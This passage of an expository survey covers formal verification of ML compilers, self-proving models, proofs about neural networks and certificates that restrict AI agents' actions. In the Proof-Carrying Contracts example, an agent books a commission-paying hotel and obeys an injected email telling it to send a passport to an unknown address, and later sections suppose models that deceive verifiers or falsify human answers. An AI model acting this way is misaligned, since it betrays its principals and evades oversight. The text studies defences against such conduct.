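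Even with a perfect kernel, users have to assume that the logic is consistent, because by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem no consistent logic of this strength can prove its own consistency. *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$* (2026) shows that this assumption is enough for a claim such as "this program never violates its safety policy". If the claim were false, some particular run would violate the policy, and the logic could confirm this by calculation. A proof of the claim would then contradict the calculation, so a consistent logic cannot prove a false claim of this kind. In practice, the software is a greater danger than the logic. The Lean postmortem describes the Collatz bug as an error in the implementation, not in the logic.

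Philipp's system makes the unchecked part much smaller. A person has to review about 5,100 lines of specifications, out of roughly 132,000 lines of Isabelle and Rust. The LRAT specification in Isabelle takes only 26 lines. Another 9,800 lines or so, which read input, print verdicts and enforce the rules, are neither proved correct nor reviewed by a person. Users must also trust Isabelle's kernel, several compilers, and the part of Verus that first translates Rust programs. Philipp knows of three bugs in that part, each of which lets Verus accept a false claim about a program. Certificates don't catch these bugs, because they show only that Z3's answer is correct for the translated problem, not that the translation is correct. The bugs don't affect his own results, because the Isabelle checkers do not use Verus.

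A second checker makes the remainder more reliable only if it fails in different places. The Collatz disproof needed two separate bugs, so checking with nanoda made the attack harder. But the bug that both checkers shared needed only one exploit. Another checker, lean4lean, also had the Collatz bug because its developers had copied that part of the official kernel's design. Philipp's two checkers run on different compilers and were verified with different tools, but models from one family wrote both. He suggests having a second model family write one checker in each pair. This would help most with the specifications and input readers, where no proof would expose a mistake that both models made.

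## Compilers for neural networks

Philipp's checkers deal with formulas that either have a solution or don't. A checker for compiled neural networks is harder to specify, because a compiled network's numbers rarely match the original's exactly and someone has to decide which differences are errors.

Neural networks compute with tensors, which are arrays of numbers with any number of axes. A vector has one axis and a matrix has two. The number of axes is the tensor's rank. To run or train a network, a framework such as PyTorch first turns the model's Python code into a graph. Each node is an operation, such as a matrix multiplication, and each edge carries a tensor. For training, the software adds a second graph that calculates how to adjust the network's weights. The framework and the compiler then transform these graphs in several ways:

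- They replace groups of operations with cheaper equivalents.
- They fuse neighbouring operations into one routine, so that intermediate results stay in fast memory on the chip.
- They split large tensors across many chips and add operations that exchange results between them.
- They generate instructions for a particular type of chip.

### Errors in XLA and PyTorch

XLA is the compiler Google uses for its TPU chips. Its developers run nearly 200,000 test cases, most of them on several kinds of hardware or simulator. Even so, Cano, Saadat and colleagues (2026), in *XLA from the Trenches*, report that a new testing system at Google led to fixes for more than 142 bugs, with another 103 under review. Most of the 142 silently produced wrong numbers. The bugs were spread across the compiler:

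| Part of XLA | Share of bugs |
|---|---|
| Code generation for the main TPU cores | 43% |
| Simplifying and rewriting the graph | 25% |
| Number conversions and emulated arithmetic | 14% |
| Code generation for SparseCores, a second type of core | 10% |
| Custom routines | 8% |

These figures don't measure how often users encounter such bugs, partly because Cano and colleagues steered the search away from crashes and towards silent errors.

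In one case, a program converted 1.75 to an integer, which gives 1, then back to a floating-point number, and computed the running totals of four copies of the result. The totals should have been 1, 2, 3 and 4. XLA has a shortcut that multiplies a constant by 1, 2, 3 and so on, but it left out the conversion to an integer and returned 1.75, 3.5, 5.25 and 7. In another case, a program wrote a single value to position 5 of an array with 300 elements. The compiler numbered the positions with 8-bit integers, which wrap around after 256 values, so position 261 was also numbered 5 and received the value.

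Some bugs reached customers. XLA processes large tensors in pieces, and one fused operation wrote to the same piece of the output twice. It overwrote the first result instead of adding the second to it, and a customer's evaluation scores fell by a factor of 100. Google's tests had flagged the problem a few days earlier, but nobody had fixed it yet.

That warning came from an autotuner, software Google already used to make programs faster. It tries many ways of dividing an operation into pieces and keeps the fastest. Cano and colleagues had it also compare each version's output with that of the default version. AI agents also read the compiler's code, write tests for it and draft repairs, which people review.

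Errors can also occur before the compiler has a graph. PyTorch's front end, TorchDynamo, builds the graph by simulating the model's Python code. *Demystifying Deep Learning Compiler Frontend Bugs* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined 123 fixed TorchDynamo bugs. Of these, 88 caused crashes, 28 made the compiled program behave differently from the original, and 7 caused timeouts. In one example, a programmer had defined when two objects count as equal, but the compiled program did not use this definition when it evaluated "not equal". Silent errors may be more common than these counts suggest, because users are more likely to notice and report a crash.

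Yuan and colleagues then had a language model write 170 tests based on the causes of the known bugs. The tests revealed 23 new bugs, 15 of which developers had confirmed. A checker that starts from TorchDynamo's graph can't catch such errors, because the graph is already wrong.

### A proof for tensors of every rank and size

XLA simplifies graphs with hundreds of rewrite rules, most of which are supposed to work for tensors of any rank and size. Arora, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *TensorRight*, show with an invented rule why testing a few examples isn't enough. One side of the rule keeps the first half of a tensor along each axis, while the other side keeps every second element. Both then replace an element with 0 if its position along every axis is at least 1, counting from 0. Take a vector and a matrix as inputs:

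| Input | First half, then zeros | Every second element, then zeros |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| 4×4 matrix with the numbers 1 to 16, row by row | (1, 2), (5, 0) | (1, 3), (9, 0) |

The two sides are equal for every vector but not for matrices, because the first row and the first column of a matrix keep their values. A proof for rank 1 would therefore not extend to rank 2.

TensorRight proves rules for all ranks. The user writes a rule in a small language in which one symbol can stand for any number of similar axes. Arora and colleagues proved that each rule has a limit such that if the rule holds for every rank up to the limit, it holds for all higher ranks too. TensorRight calculates this limit and uses the SMT solver Z3 to check each rank up to it. Each check treats the sizes of the axes as unknown whole numbers, so it covers all sizes.

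Arora and colleagues studied 175 rules from XLA. They could express 121 of them in TensorRight's language and proved 115 of those, almost all within a second each. Two earlier automatic tools, TASO and PET, verified 6 and 16 of the rules, and only with limits on rank or size. TensorRight doesn't support operations that depend on how a tensor is laid out in memory, such as reshaping.

TensorRight can also help developers make a rule more general. XLA has a rule that merges padding, which adds zeros around a tensor, into the convolution that follows. The rule doesn't apply when either operation also inserts gaps between elements. In a code comment, the developers write that they "cowardly refuse to think about" that case. TensorRight proved a version that covers gaps. For example, if the padding adds 3 zeros at the start and the convolution then puts one zero between neighbouring elements,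 the first original element ends up after 6 zeros, so the merged operation must add 6 zeros at the start instead of 3.

Like Trivet's, these proofs cover the rules as written down, not the compiler's own code. They also don't cover XLA's code generators, where Google found the largest share of bugs.

### Comparing one device with many

Splitting a model across chips causes errors of its own. Suppose a program multiplies the row (1, 2, 3, 4) by the column (5, 6, 7, 8):

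1·5 + 2·6 + 3·7 + 4·8 = 70.

If two chips each do half of the work, one gets 5 + 12 = 17 and the other 21 + 32 = 53. An operation called all-reduce then adds these partial sums and gives both chips the total, 70. If the program omits the all-reduce, the chips continue with 17 and 53, and if it runs it twice, both end up with 140. Neither mistake changes the shape of a tensor, so the program may run without an error message.

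*Verifying Computational Graphs in Production-Grade Distributed Machine Learning Frameworks* (Zulkifli, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) presents Scalify, a tool that looks for such mistakes. Scalify compares the distributed graph with the same model's single-device graph, which serves as the specification. It uses equality saturation, a method that groups expressions known to be equal. Rewrite rules add expressions to a group but never remove any. Applying the same operation to equal expressions gives equal results, so those results also go into one group. The check succeeds when the outputs of the two graphs end up in the same group.

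Scalify also records how each tensor on the chips relates to the original. In the example, it reasons as follows:

1. Each chip holds half of the row and half of the column.
2. Multiplying these halves gives each chip a partial sum.
3. The all-reduce turns the partial sums into the full result on every chip.

If the all-reduce is missing, a later addition may combine a partial sum with a different kind of tensor. No rule covers this combination, so Scalify reports the addition and its source line. The developer still has to work out that an all-reduce is missing.

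Layout errors are harder to see. A 2×3 matrix with rows (1, 2, 3) and (4, 5, 6) can become a 3×2 matrix in two ways. Reshaping keeps the numbers in order and gives rows (1, 2), (3, 4), (5, 6), while transposing swaps rows and columns and gives (1, 4), (2, 5), (3, 6). Scalify gives each axis a symbol and tracks the symbols through these operations, so it can distinguish the two results even though they have the same shape.

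To handle large models, Scalify examines one layer at a time and reuses the result for layers with the same structure. Zulkifli and colleagues tested it on graphs for 32 cores of Amazon's Trainium chips. The checks ran on an ordinary six-core processor with 16 GB of memory:

| Model | Layers | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 48 s |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 80 | 1 min 40 s |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 126 | 2 min 37 s |
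| Mixtral-8x7B | 32 | 1 min 52 s |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 56 | 3 min 1 s |

The time grows with the number of layers but not with the size of the tensors or the number of cores. Without the division into layers, Scalify ran out of resources on the smallest Llama model.

Zulkifli and colleagues recreated 19 known bugs from several frameworks in Amazon's software, and Scalify detected 17 of them. The two it missed arose outside the part of the process that builds the graph. Eight of the 19 were missing or redundant all-reduces. Scalify also found five new bugs in Amazon's frameworks. The experiments covered only graphs for running models, not for training them. Scalify's acceptance of a graph guarantees that the graph is correct only if its rules are correct, and people wrote these by hand. Scalify may also reject a correct graph because it lacks a suitable rule.

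*TrainVerify* (Lu, Miao and colleagues, 2025) proves that a distributed training plan is mathematically equivalent to the original model. It represents the values in both versions as symbolic formulas, and keeps the formulas manageable by dividing the work into stages and using smaller tensors in place of the real ones. It verified plans for training Llama 3 with 405 billion parameters and DeepSeek-V3 with 671 billion.

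According to Zulkifli and colleagues, TrainVerify takes days for a model the size of Llama-3.1-405B because it reasons about individual elements with an SMT solver. They add that it needs detailed records of how tensors correspond, which many frameworks don't keep. Scalify takes a few minutes, but the comparison is not quite fair because its graphs were for inference, and a training plan includes more work.

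Both tools compare two versions of one program, but separate teams may implement the same model independently. *Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models* (Zhan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) compares models in Hugging Face's Transformers library with versions in vLLM, a system for running models quickly. Its tool, Emerge, also uses equality saturation but proposes its own rewrite rules. It runs both versions and looks for intermediate tensors with matching values.

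For example, Emerge found that one version cuts a tensor into pieces of length 512 while the other cuts it into three equal pieces. The two cuts give the same result only if the axis has length 3·512 = 1,536, so the rule includes this condition. An SMT solver can prove such a rule. For routines whose inner workings Emerge can't analyze, it tests the rule on random inputs instead. Emerge detected 10 of 13 known bugs and 8 new ones, which developers confirmed.

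### From the graph to the chip

Some chips can carry out a whole layer of a network after a single command. To use such a chip, the compiler must replace part of the graph with commands that configure the chip, load the data and start the calculation. *Verification of Compiler-to-Accelerator Mappings for Machine Learning Accelerators* (Gaonkar, He and colleagues, 2026) describes Bolt, a system for proving that these commands compute the same result as the part of the graph they replace.

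Their most complex example is a linear layer, which multiplies the inputs by a matrix of weights and adds a constant to each result. On the FlexASR accelerator, one start command triggers 27 nested or successive loops in the hardware. The chip also stores the data in a different order from the original tensors. Standard tools that copy out each pass of a loop can't handle so many loops.

Bolt breaks the proof into steps. A person first rewrites the software version so that its loops correspond to those that do arithmetic on the chip, then specifies where each tensor element is in the chip's memory after each pass. From this, Bolt builds one program that runs both versions side by side, with invariants that relate their data, and Z3 checks the invariants. Marinov's checker also executed two programs together, but the compiler produced his certificates. The combined program for the linear layer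 has 29 loops, nested up to seven deep.

Gaonkar and colleagues verified several replacements for two accelerators. The compiler can reuse each verified replacement, but the proof covers only particular tensor sizes, because Z3 performed poorly when the sizes were unknown. The proofs also depend on a formal description of the chip, which may contain mistakes, as Axon's processor model did.

### When equal formulas give different numbers

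Compilers for neural networks constantly change the order of additions, for instance when they split a sum across chips. With exact arithmetic, this would make no difference, but computers round their results. In double precision, the usual 64-bit format, only even whole numbers can be represented near 10^16. This leads to:

(10^16 - 10^16) + 1 = 0 + 1 = 1

10^16 + (-10^16 + 1) = 10^16 - 10^16 = 0

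In the second line, -10^16 + 1 is halfway between two representable numbers, and the standard rule rounds it to -10^16, so the 1 is lost. Neural networks often use less precise formats, where this happens with much smaller numbers. In a common 16-bit format, 2,048 + 1 gives 2,048.

A checker that required identical results would therefore reject many of the optimizations that make large networks practical. It would also treat the original order as correct, although programmers often choose it arbitrarily. If the original program used the second formula above and the compiler changed it to the first, the compiled program would be more accurate.

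One solution is to reason about real numbers, as TrainVerify does. Scalify's rule that partial sums add up to the full sum also holds only for exact arithmetic. Such a proof can cover every input, but it doesn't bound rounding errors or rule out overflow. Cano and colleagues found that XLA calculated the tangent of complex numbers with a formula that is correct in exact arithmetic, but for the input 45i an intermediate result became too large for the number format, and XLA returned NaN instead of i.

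Some programs are meant to compute a rounding error. One program at Google rounded each number x to 16 bits, converted it back to 32 bits and subtracted the result from x. For x = 1.0004, the rounded number is 1 and the difference is 0.0004. XLA kept x in a 32-bit register and skipped both conversions, so it computed x - x = 0 for all 131,072 numbers in the tensor. A proof that treats these conversions as having no effect would miss this error. Scalify looks for inconsistent precision, but here the optimized graph still contained both conversions. The error arose later, when XLA generated code for the fused operation. Cano and colleagues found that splitting the operation to inspect it made the error disappear, because the intermediate results were then stored in memory as 16-bit numbers.

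Another response is to run both programs and allow a small difference between their results. Google's tests do this, and Emerge allows a difference of 0.01 by default when it looks for matching tensors. This accounts for real rounding, but only on the inputs tested. The limit is also hard to choose. An absolute limit of 0.01 would reject the results 1 and 0 above, which differ only because of the order of addition, but would accept a wrong result of 0 in place of 0.0004.

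Cano and colleagues say that developers will ignore a testing tool with even 5% false alarms. Random inputs caused many false alarms by producing square roots of negative numbers or divisions by zero. The testing system therefore works backwards through the graph to find inputs that avoid these problems. It also imitates the TPU's approximations of functions such as exp.

### A limit on how often predictions change

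A user may not care about small numerical differences if the network still makes the same prediction. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ProCerDCL*, estimate how often compilation changes the prediction. Their method draws random inputs from a fixed distribution, runs both versions and counts disagreements. If p is the true probability of a disagreement, ProCerDCL gives one of three answers:

- YES: p is at most a chosen limit θ.
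- NO: p is greater than θ + η, where η is a chosen margin.
- NONE: the evidence is insufficient.

The user also chooses δ, the maximum probability of a wrong YES, and the same limit applies to a wrong NO. A YES requires many tests, because two versions that disagree on 1% of inputs will still show no disagreement in 100 random tests with probability 0.99^100, or about 37%. If the results were checked only once, ruling out a disagreement rate above 0.1% with a 5% risk of error would take about 3,000 random inputs with no disagreement, since 0.999^3,000 is about 0.05. ProCerDCL checks the results repeatedly so that it can stop early, and corrects for the extra chances of error this creates.

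ProCerDCL tested two compilers, TorchInductor and TensorRT, by sampling small random changes to individual inputs, such as images. With θ at 0.1%, 840 combinations of input and compiler produced 817 YES answers, 4 NO and 19 NONE. A NO shows a disagreement but doesn't prove that the compiler has a bug, since ordinary rounding can change a close decision.

A YES covers only the chosen distribution of images, and small random changes to one image may not resemble the inputs the compiled network will receive in use. A compiled network can also get a YES despite numerical errors that leave the prediction unchanged. The calculation assumes that each version always gives the same answer to the same input. Cano and colleagues describe TPU bugs that break this assumption, such as code that reads memory before anything has been written there.

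A specification could also permit any order of addition, just as C permits several orders of evaluation. A compiler that reorders sums would then satisfy refinement. But the specification would allow both 1 and 0 in the example above, so even a correct certificate wouldn't show that the result is accurate.

### Certificates and verdicts

Like translation validation, these methods check the compiler's work without a certificate from the compiler. When they find an error, they can often produce evidence that others can check. TensorRight can give a counterexample to a false rule, and Google's system turns its findings into small tests that fail until someone fixes the compiler.

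A positive result is harder to check independently:

| Method | What supports a positive result |
|---|---|
| TensorRight, TrainVerify | the verdict of an SMT solver |
| Scalify | the verdict of its rewriting system |
| Emerge | a list of rewrite rules, with the result of each rule's check |
| Bolt | a combined program with invariants |
| ProCerDCL | a statistical test on random inputs |

Bolt comes closest to providing a certificate. Anyone with the combined program and its invariants can have Z3 check them again, much as Dafny checks an annotated program. Others can inspect each rule in Emerge's list, but a rule that has only passed random tests has no proof. Anyone can recheck a YES from ProCerDCL by drawing new inputs, but this requires running both networks thousands of times.

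Scalify could probably produce a certificate by recording the rules that connected the two outputs. A small checker could then apply the same rules in order without searching, as an LRAT checker follows its hints. The certificate would still prove only that the two graphs agree in exact arithmetic.

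## Models that prove their answers, and proofs about models

A neural network can give a wrong answer even if a compiler has translated it perfectly. Tests measure a model's average accuracy, which doesn't establish whether a particular answer is right. *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) proposes training "self-proving" models, which prove to a verifier that each answer is correct. The verifier is a fixed program that people have written and shown to be sound.

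The proof can be an exchange between the model and the verifier, which complexity theorists call an interactive proof. The model gives an answer and responds to the verifier's queries about it, and the verifier then accepts or rejects. A verifier may use random tests, which leave a small chance of error. To check a claimed matrix product AB = C, for example, it can pick a random vector r of zeros and ones and compare A(Br) with Cr, which takes far less computation than multiplying A by B. If C is wrong, the results differ with probability at least 1/2, so 20 repetitions reduce the chance of missing the error to about one in a million.

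Amit and colleagues require two things of the verifier:

- Completeness: an honest prover exists that can convince the verifier of the correct answer for every input.
- Soundness: for every input, every wrong answer and every prover, the verifier accepts with probability at most s.

The requirement for the model is weaker. It is β-self-proving if

for a random input from a given distribution, the verifier accepts the model's answer with probability at least β.

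Suppose β is 0.96 and s is 0. The model then gives a correct answer with a valid proof for at least 96% of inputs from that distribution. This guarantee is an average, so the model might never produce a valid proof on unusual inputs. The verifier would still reject every wrong answer, because soundness holds in the worst case, even against a model designed to deceive the verifier.

The definition also covers approximate answers. If the task is to count the primes up to some number, the verifier can be designed to reject only answers that are off by more than a chosen amount. The verifier must always do less work than the honest prover, since otherwise it could compute the answer itself.

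### Learning to prove a greatest common divisor

Amit and colleagues describe two training methods, one of which, transcript learning, trains the model to reproduce records of conversations that the verifier accepted. If an efficient program can act as the honest prover, it can generate the records. Otherwise, it may be possible to start from the proof and construct the problem. For instance, factoring p - 1 for a large prime p is hard, but one can choose the factors first, say 2, 3 and 7, multiply them, add 1 and test whether the result, 43, is prime. Problems made this way may differ from those the model will meet in use.

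If the model assigns probabilities α1, α2, ..., αn to the tokens of its part of a record, it reproduces the whole record with probability α1·α2·...·αn. Transcript learning increases the average of this product. The average is a lower bound on the probability of acceptance, because the model may also produce a different valid proof, such as another pair of multipliers for the same greatest common divisor.

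The second method, reinforcement learning from verifier feedback, needs no transcripts. As in the Dafny training described earlier, the model receives a reward when the verifier accepts its output, so it must already succeed sometimes to learn. Training it first with transcript learning can ensure this.

To test both methods, Amit and colleagues trained a small transformer with 6.3 million parameters to compute greatest common divisors of numbers up to 10,000. The proof is the pair of multipliers described at the start, so the verifier asks no questions and never accepts a wrong answer. The results for 1,000 new pairs of numbers were:

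| Training | Correct answers | Correct answers with a valid proof |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | – |
| Transcript learning | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| Transcript learning, then verifier feedback | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Transcript learning with intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.0% |

The intermediate steps came from the extended Euclidean algorithm. For 46 and 39, it produces the remainders 7, 4, 3 and 1 and ends with the multipliers -11 and 13. Training records contained only the first few steps, followed by the final pair of multipliers. The models also proved answers for some numbers that need more steps than the records showed, so they had learned to do more than carry out the listed steps.

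Verifier feedback took four million iterations and more than a month on one GPU, compared with 100,000 iterations for transcript learning. It started from a weaker model than the one in the second row, so the table understates its effect.

For every 1,000 questions, the best model would give about 960 answers with a valid proof, 26 correct answers without one, and 14 wrong answers. A user can rely on the 960 but can't tell which of the other 40 are correct. An ordinary program does better on this task, because the Euclidean algorithm always finds both the answer and the proof. The experiment shows only that a model can learn to produce proofs of its answers. Each new task would need its own verifier and, with the current methods, its own model.

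### Verifiers that can make mistakes

The training method is more widely used than the proofs. Amit and colleagues regard reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, now common in training language models, as an implementation of their second method. But the check in such training often compares the model's answer with a known one, which works for training questions but gives the user no certificate for a new question.

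Many questions also have no verifier that can be proved sound. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) therefore studies verifiers that are themselves trained models. *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) shows that if a finite set of candidates includes a correct verifier, a learner can construct one that remains sound and rejects valid reasoning less often as it sees more examples. A language model used as a verifier has no such guarantee. *Trust but Verify: Prover-Verifier Deliberation for Selective LLM Prediction* (2026) reports that on Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult test, the answers such a verifier accepted were hardly more accurate than those it rejected. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) treats a person as the verifier and sets separate limits on the person's mistakes and on the model's failures to answer legitimate questions.

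Learning to prove answers may also make a model slightly worse at finding them. In the gcd experiment, accuracy fell from 99.8% to 98.6%. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) proposes training a second model to prove the answers and leaving the model that finds them unchanged.

### Proving that small changes don't matter

A self-proving model needs a new proof for every answer, but a proof about the network itself can cover many inputs at once. The most common kind establishes robustness, for example that small changes to an image won't change how the network classifies it.

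Consider a network with one input x between -1 and 1. It computes h, which equals x if x is positive and 0 otherwise, and then the score

y = 3 + 2x - 3h.

The network keeps its classification as long as y is positive. A quick estimate takes the worst value of each term separately. With x = -1 and h = 1, the score would be 3 - 2 - 3 = -2, so this estimate proves nothing. But h can't be 1 when x is -1. A better proof considers two cases:

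| Case | Score | Lowest possible score |
|---|---|---|
| x ≤ 0, so h = 0 | 3 + 2x | 1 |
| x ≥ 0, so h = x | 3 - x | 2 |

The score is therefore always at least 1. A certificate can list the cases and, for each one, the multipliers that combine the known inequalities into the result, as SMT certificates do for linear arithmetic. Isac, Barrett and colleagues added such certificates to Marabou, a neural network verifier, in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022). They tested it on networks for avoiding aircraft collisions, each with only 300 units like h. A network with n such units can have up to 2^n cases, although a verifier can usually rule out most of them early.

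### Proofs of a transformer's accuracy

Proving that a network is robust around one image does not show how often it is right overall. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) proves lower bounds on a model's accuracy over all possible inputs. Its main experiment used 151 small transformers, each trained to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63.

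Each proof has two parts. The first is a theorem about a program C:

for any model M of this type, C(M) is at most the accuracy of M.

The second is a record of running C on the weights of the actual model. The number of arithmetic operations in this run serves as the length of the proof:

| Method | Operations | Accuracy proved, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Try all inputs | 2^47 (141 trillion) | 99.92% |
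| Try inputs with at most three different numbers | 2^25 (34 million) | 95.31% |
| Also replace parts of the calculation with worst-case estimates | 2^21 (2 million) | 70.2% |
| The same, with simpler estimates | 2^21 (2 million) | 34.9% |

The first method works only because there are so few possible inputs (64^4, or about 17 million). The shorter proofs rely on knowing how the model works. Gross and colleagues found that it gives each number a weight, with 50 weighted about 3.4 times as heavily as 49, and copies the number with the largest weight. The order of the numbers hardly matters.

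The second method uses a mathematical property of these transformers. Suppose the model is right on every input that contains 50, ends in 30 and has only 10s elsewhere, and on every such input with only 20s elsewhere. Then it must also be right on a mixture such as 10, 20, 50, 30, so C needs to test only the simpler inputs. But if the model fails on one of those, C has to count the mixture as wrong even though the model may get it right, so the proved accuracy is lower than the true accuracy.

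The third method loses more, for the same reason as the quick estimate of the score y. Suppose two parts of the calculation depend on the same number. For one value of that number they contribute 3 and 1, and for the other they contribute 1 and 4, so the sum is either 4 or 5. Taking the smallest contribution from each part separately gives 1 + 1 = 2, a combination that never occurs. Gross and colleagues recovered some of this loss by moving the part of the second contribution that depends mainly on the shared number into the first calculation, which raised the bound from 34.9% to 70.2% with about the same number of operations.

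The losses multiply when a proof simplifies several matrices in a row. The matrix that determines the weights has one dominant component, about 620 times as large as the next, so a simple approximation of it is very accurate. But this matrix is the product of several others. When Gross and colleagues approximated each of those separately, they had to allow for the worst way the errors could combine, which made the proof useless. The actual errors mostly don't combine this way, but nobody has found a short explanation for this, which a proof would need.

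This is a serious obstacle for larger models, which multiply many more matrices. The transformers in the experiment have one layer and 8,320 weights, without the feed-forward layers or normalization steps of ordinary language models. Gross and colleagues suggest replacing worst-case bounds with estimates of what typically happens, but the results would no longer be proofs. For now, the method may be more useful for research on how models work. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) discusses using it to assess explanations, since a better explanation of a model leads to a shorter proof or a tighter bound.

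### Proving which model ran

Proofs about much larger models exist, but they establish something else. A customer who sends a prompt to a hosted language model can't tell whether the company ran the model it advertised or a cheaper one. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, describes a system that proves which model produced a text. The company first publishes a commitment, a short cryptographic fingerprint of the model's weights. Each proof then states:

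the model with these weights, given this prompt and this random seed, produces exactly this text.

Sable avoids the rounding problems described in the previous section by replacing the model with a version that uses only whole numbers, so that every calculation has exactly one correct result. The proof system calculates with remainders after division by a prime number of about 2.1 billion. This makes proofs faster but could let false equations pass. If the prime were 7, for example, 3·4 = 5 would pass, because 12 and 5 leave the same remainder. Sable prevents this by ensuring that the numbers in its equations stay small enough.

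On one GPU, Sable took 92.5 seconds to prove a run of the 32-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-32B on 4,096 tokens. The proof took 41 to 50 times as long as running the model and cost about 6 cents. It takes up 135 MiB, and one processor core can check it in 19 seconds. The proof is for the whole-number version of the model, whose most likely next token differed from the original's at about 14% of positions in one test. The proofs reveal a little about the weights, so Sable is suitable only for models whose weights are already public.

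Solberg also describes FlashProve, a system from Anthropic that generates proofs for runs of a 400-billion-parameter model while keeping its weights secret. Anthropic proved its protocol correct in Lean but only tested the software that implements it. Each proof checks a single token by default, and the proofs don't cover random sampling.

If a model claims that the greatest common divisor of 212 and 60 is 2, Sable can prove that the model gave this answer, even though the gcd checker would reject it. The gcd checker accepts the correct answer, 4, whichever model produced it, so a customer who paid for a particular model still wouldn't know whether they got it. Proving how a model ran is possible at a much larger scale than proving its answer correct, because the proof only has to follow each calculation, without showing why the result is right.

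### Certificates for what an agent does

AI agents book flights, send documents and make payments, so a wrong output can have immediate consequences. Several proposals would require a certificate before an AI system may act.

The most ambitious proposal, *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), combines a mathematical model of how the AI system affects the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier. The certificate would state that the system meets the specification, provided that the world behaves as the model describes. This would extend a compiler's certificate to everything a system might do.

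Gabbay (2026), in *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI*, proposes certificates for single actions. The certificate would state that an action satisfies a formal policy. The method translates the policy into a formula that equals 0 if the action complies and is positive otherwise. An equation becomes a squared difference, "and" becomes a sum, and "or" becomes a product. Suppose an agent may pay exactly 50 euros, to account 7 or account 9. For an amount a and an account r, the formula is

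(a - 50)² + (r - 7)²·(r - 9)².

A payment of 50 euros to account 9 gives 0, the same payment to account 8 gives 1, and a payment of 60 euros to account 7 gives 100. A cryptographic proof can show that the result is 0, if necessary without revealing the amount or the account. Gabbay works out the translation but leaves open many questions about a full implementation.

*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) applies proof-carrying code to an agent's tool calls, which are requests to programs outside the model, for example to book a room. Before each call, the agent must prove in Lean that the call will keep to an agreed contract. A program called the Airlock works out what the agent has to prove, checks the proof and only then carries out the call. The proof shows that every clause of the contract will hold throughout the call, for any response the tool's formal description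 allows.

In their main example, a family hires a travel agency's agent to arrange a three-night trip and a visa. The contract has three clauses:

- The agent may commit at most 2,000 euros, including fees.
- It may send the passport only to the consulate.
- It may book only hotels with a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10.

The agent first tries to book a hotel that pays the agency a commission. The hotel has no rating yet, so no valid proof exists and the Airlock blocks the booking. The agent requests a rating twice and gets 5 both times. It then books another hotel, rated 8, for 900 euros. A second night at that price would still fit the budget, but the agent could not prove compliance for a third, which would bring the total to 2,700 euros. Later, the agent receives an email with instructions to send the passport to an unknown address. It tries to do so, and the Airlock blocks this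 too. Once the agent proves that it has completed the bookings and obtained the visa, the Airlock releases the agency's fee of 300 euros.

Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the clauses hold for any agent, however badly it behaves, so the Airlock doesn't need to detect the conflict of interest or the malicious email. This holds only if the agent has no other way to reach the money or the passport. The parties must also trust the Airlock's software, the proof checker and the formal descriptions of the tools.

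### Harm without a definition

All three proposals need a formal statement of what the agent must not do, and nobody has one for "harmless". The travel contract shows the problem on a small scale. The family wants a suitable hotel, but the contract requires only a recorded rating of at least 7. An AI model with a fixed prompt produces this rating from photos and reviews, and the contract treats the rating as correct. If the photos are misleading, the agent can prove that it complied even if it books a bad hotel.

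The formal description of the world can also be wrong. If a hotel charges more than the booking tool's description allows, the family may exceed its budget even though every proof was valid. Axon's model of the ARM processor had mistakes too, but a processor has a published specification and can run thousands of tests in minutes. No comparable specification exists for traffic, a disease or how people react to what an AI system tells them.

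Supporters don't claim to have solved this. Gabbay says that a certificate doesn't show that the specification is the right one, and Ciliberto and colleagues accept that enforcement can't repair a bad contract. They argue that useful guarantees don't require a general definition of harm. Many tasks involve the same few operations, such as payments and bookings, so experts can review standard clauses and tool descriptions once and others can reuse them. The contract also records who is responsible for each remaining assumption. Dalrymple and colleagues ask for quantitative guarantees, such as an upper limit on the probability of harm. These allow the model of the world to include uncertainty.

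When a question needs human judgment, a proof could refer to people's answers instead of a formula. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) studies how a verifier could check a computation that relies on these answers while asking people only a few questions. The paper cites a proof that this is impossible in general, because a single false answer may change the result, so the verifier would have to check them all. It becomes possible if the result is robust, for example if changing up to 5% of the answers can never alter it. A model would then have to falsify more than 5% of the answers to cheat, and 60 random checks would find a false one with a probability of over 95%. The verifier uses an interactive proof to check the rest of the computation.

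Safety questions often lack this robustness. Chen and colleagues give the example of a long legal contract in which every passage must be correct. If just one of 1,000 passages is bad, 60 random checks would probably miss it. Asking several people about each passage reduces honest mistakes, but a cheating model would still need to falsify only the few answers about the bad passage.

The supporters' reply is convincing for payments and document access, where software controls the action and a short rule captures most of what people want. It is much weaker for an agent that gives medical advice. The Airlock could prove that the agent messaged only the right patient, but whether the advice does harm depends on the patient's condition and what the patient does next.
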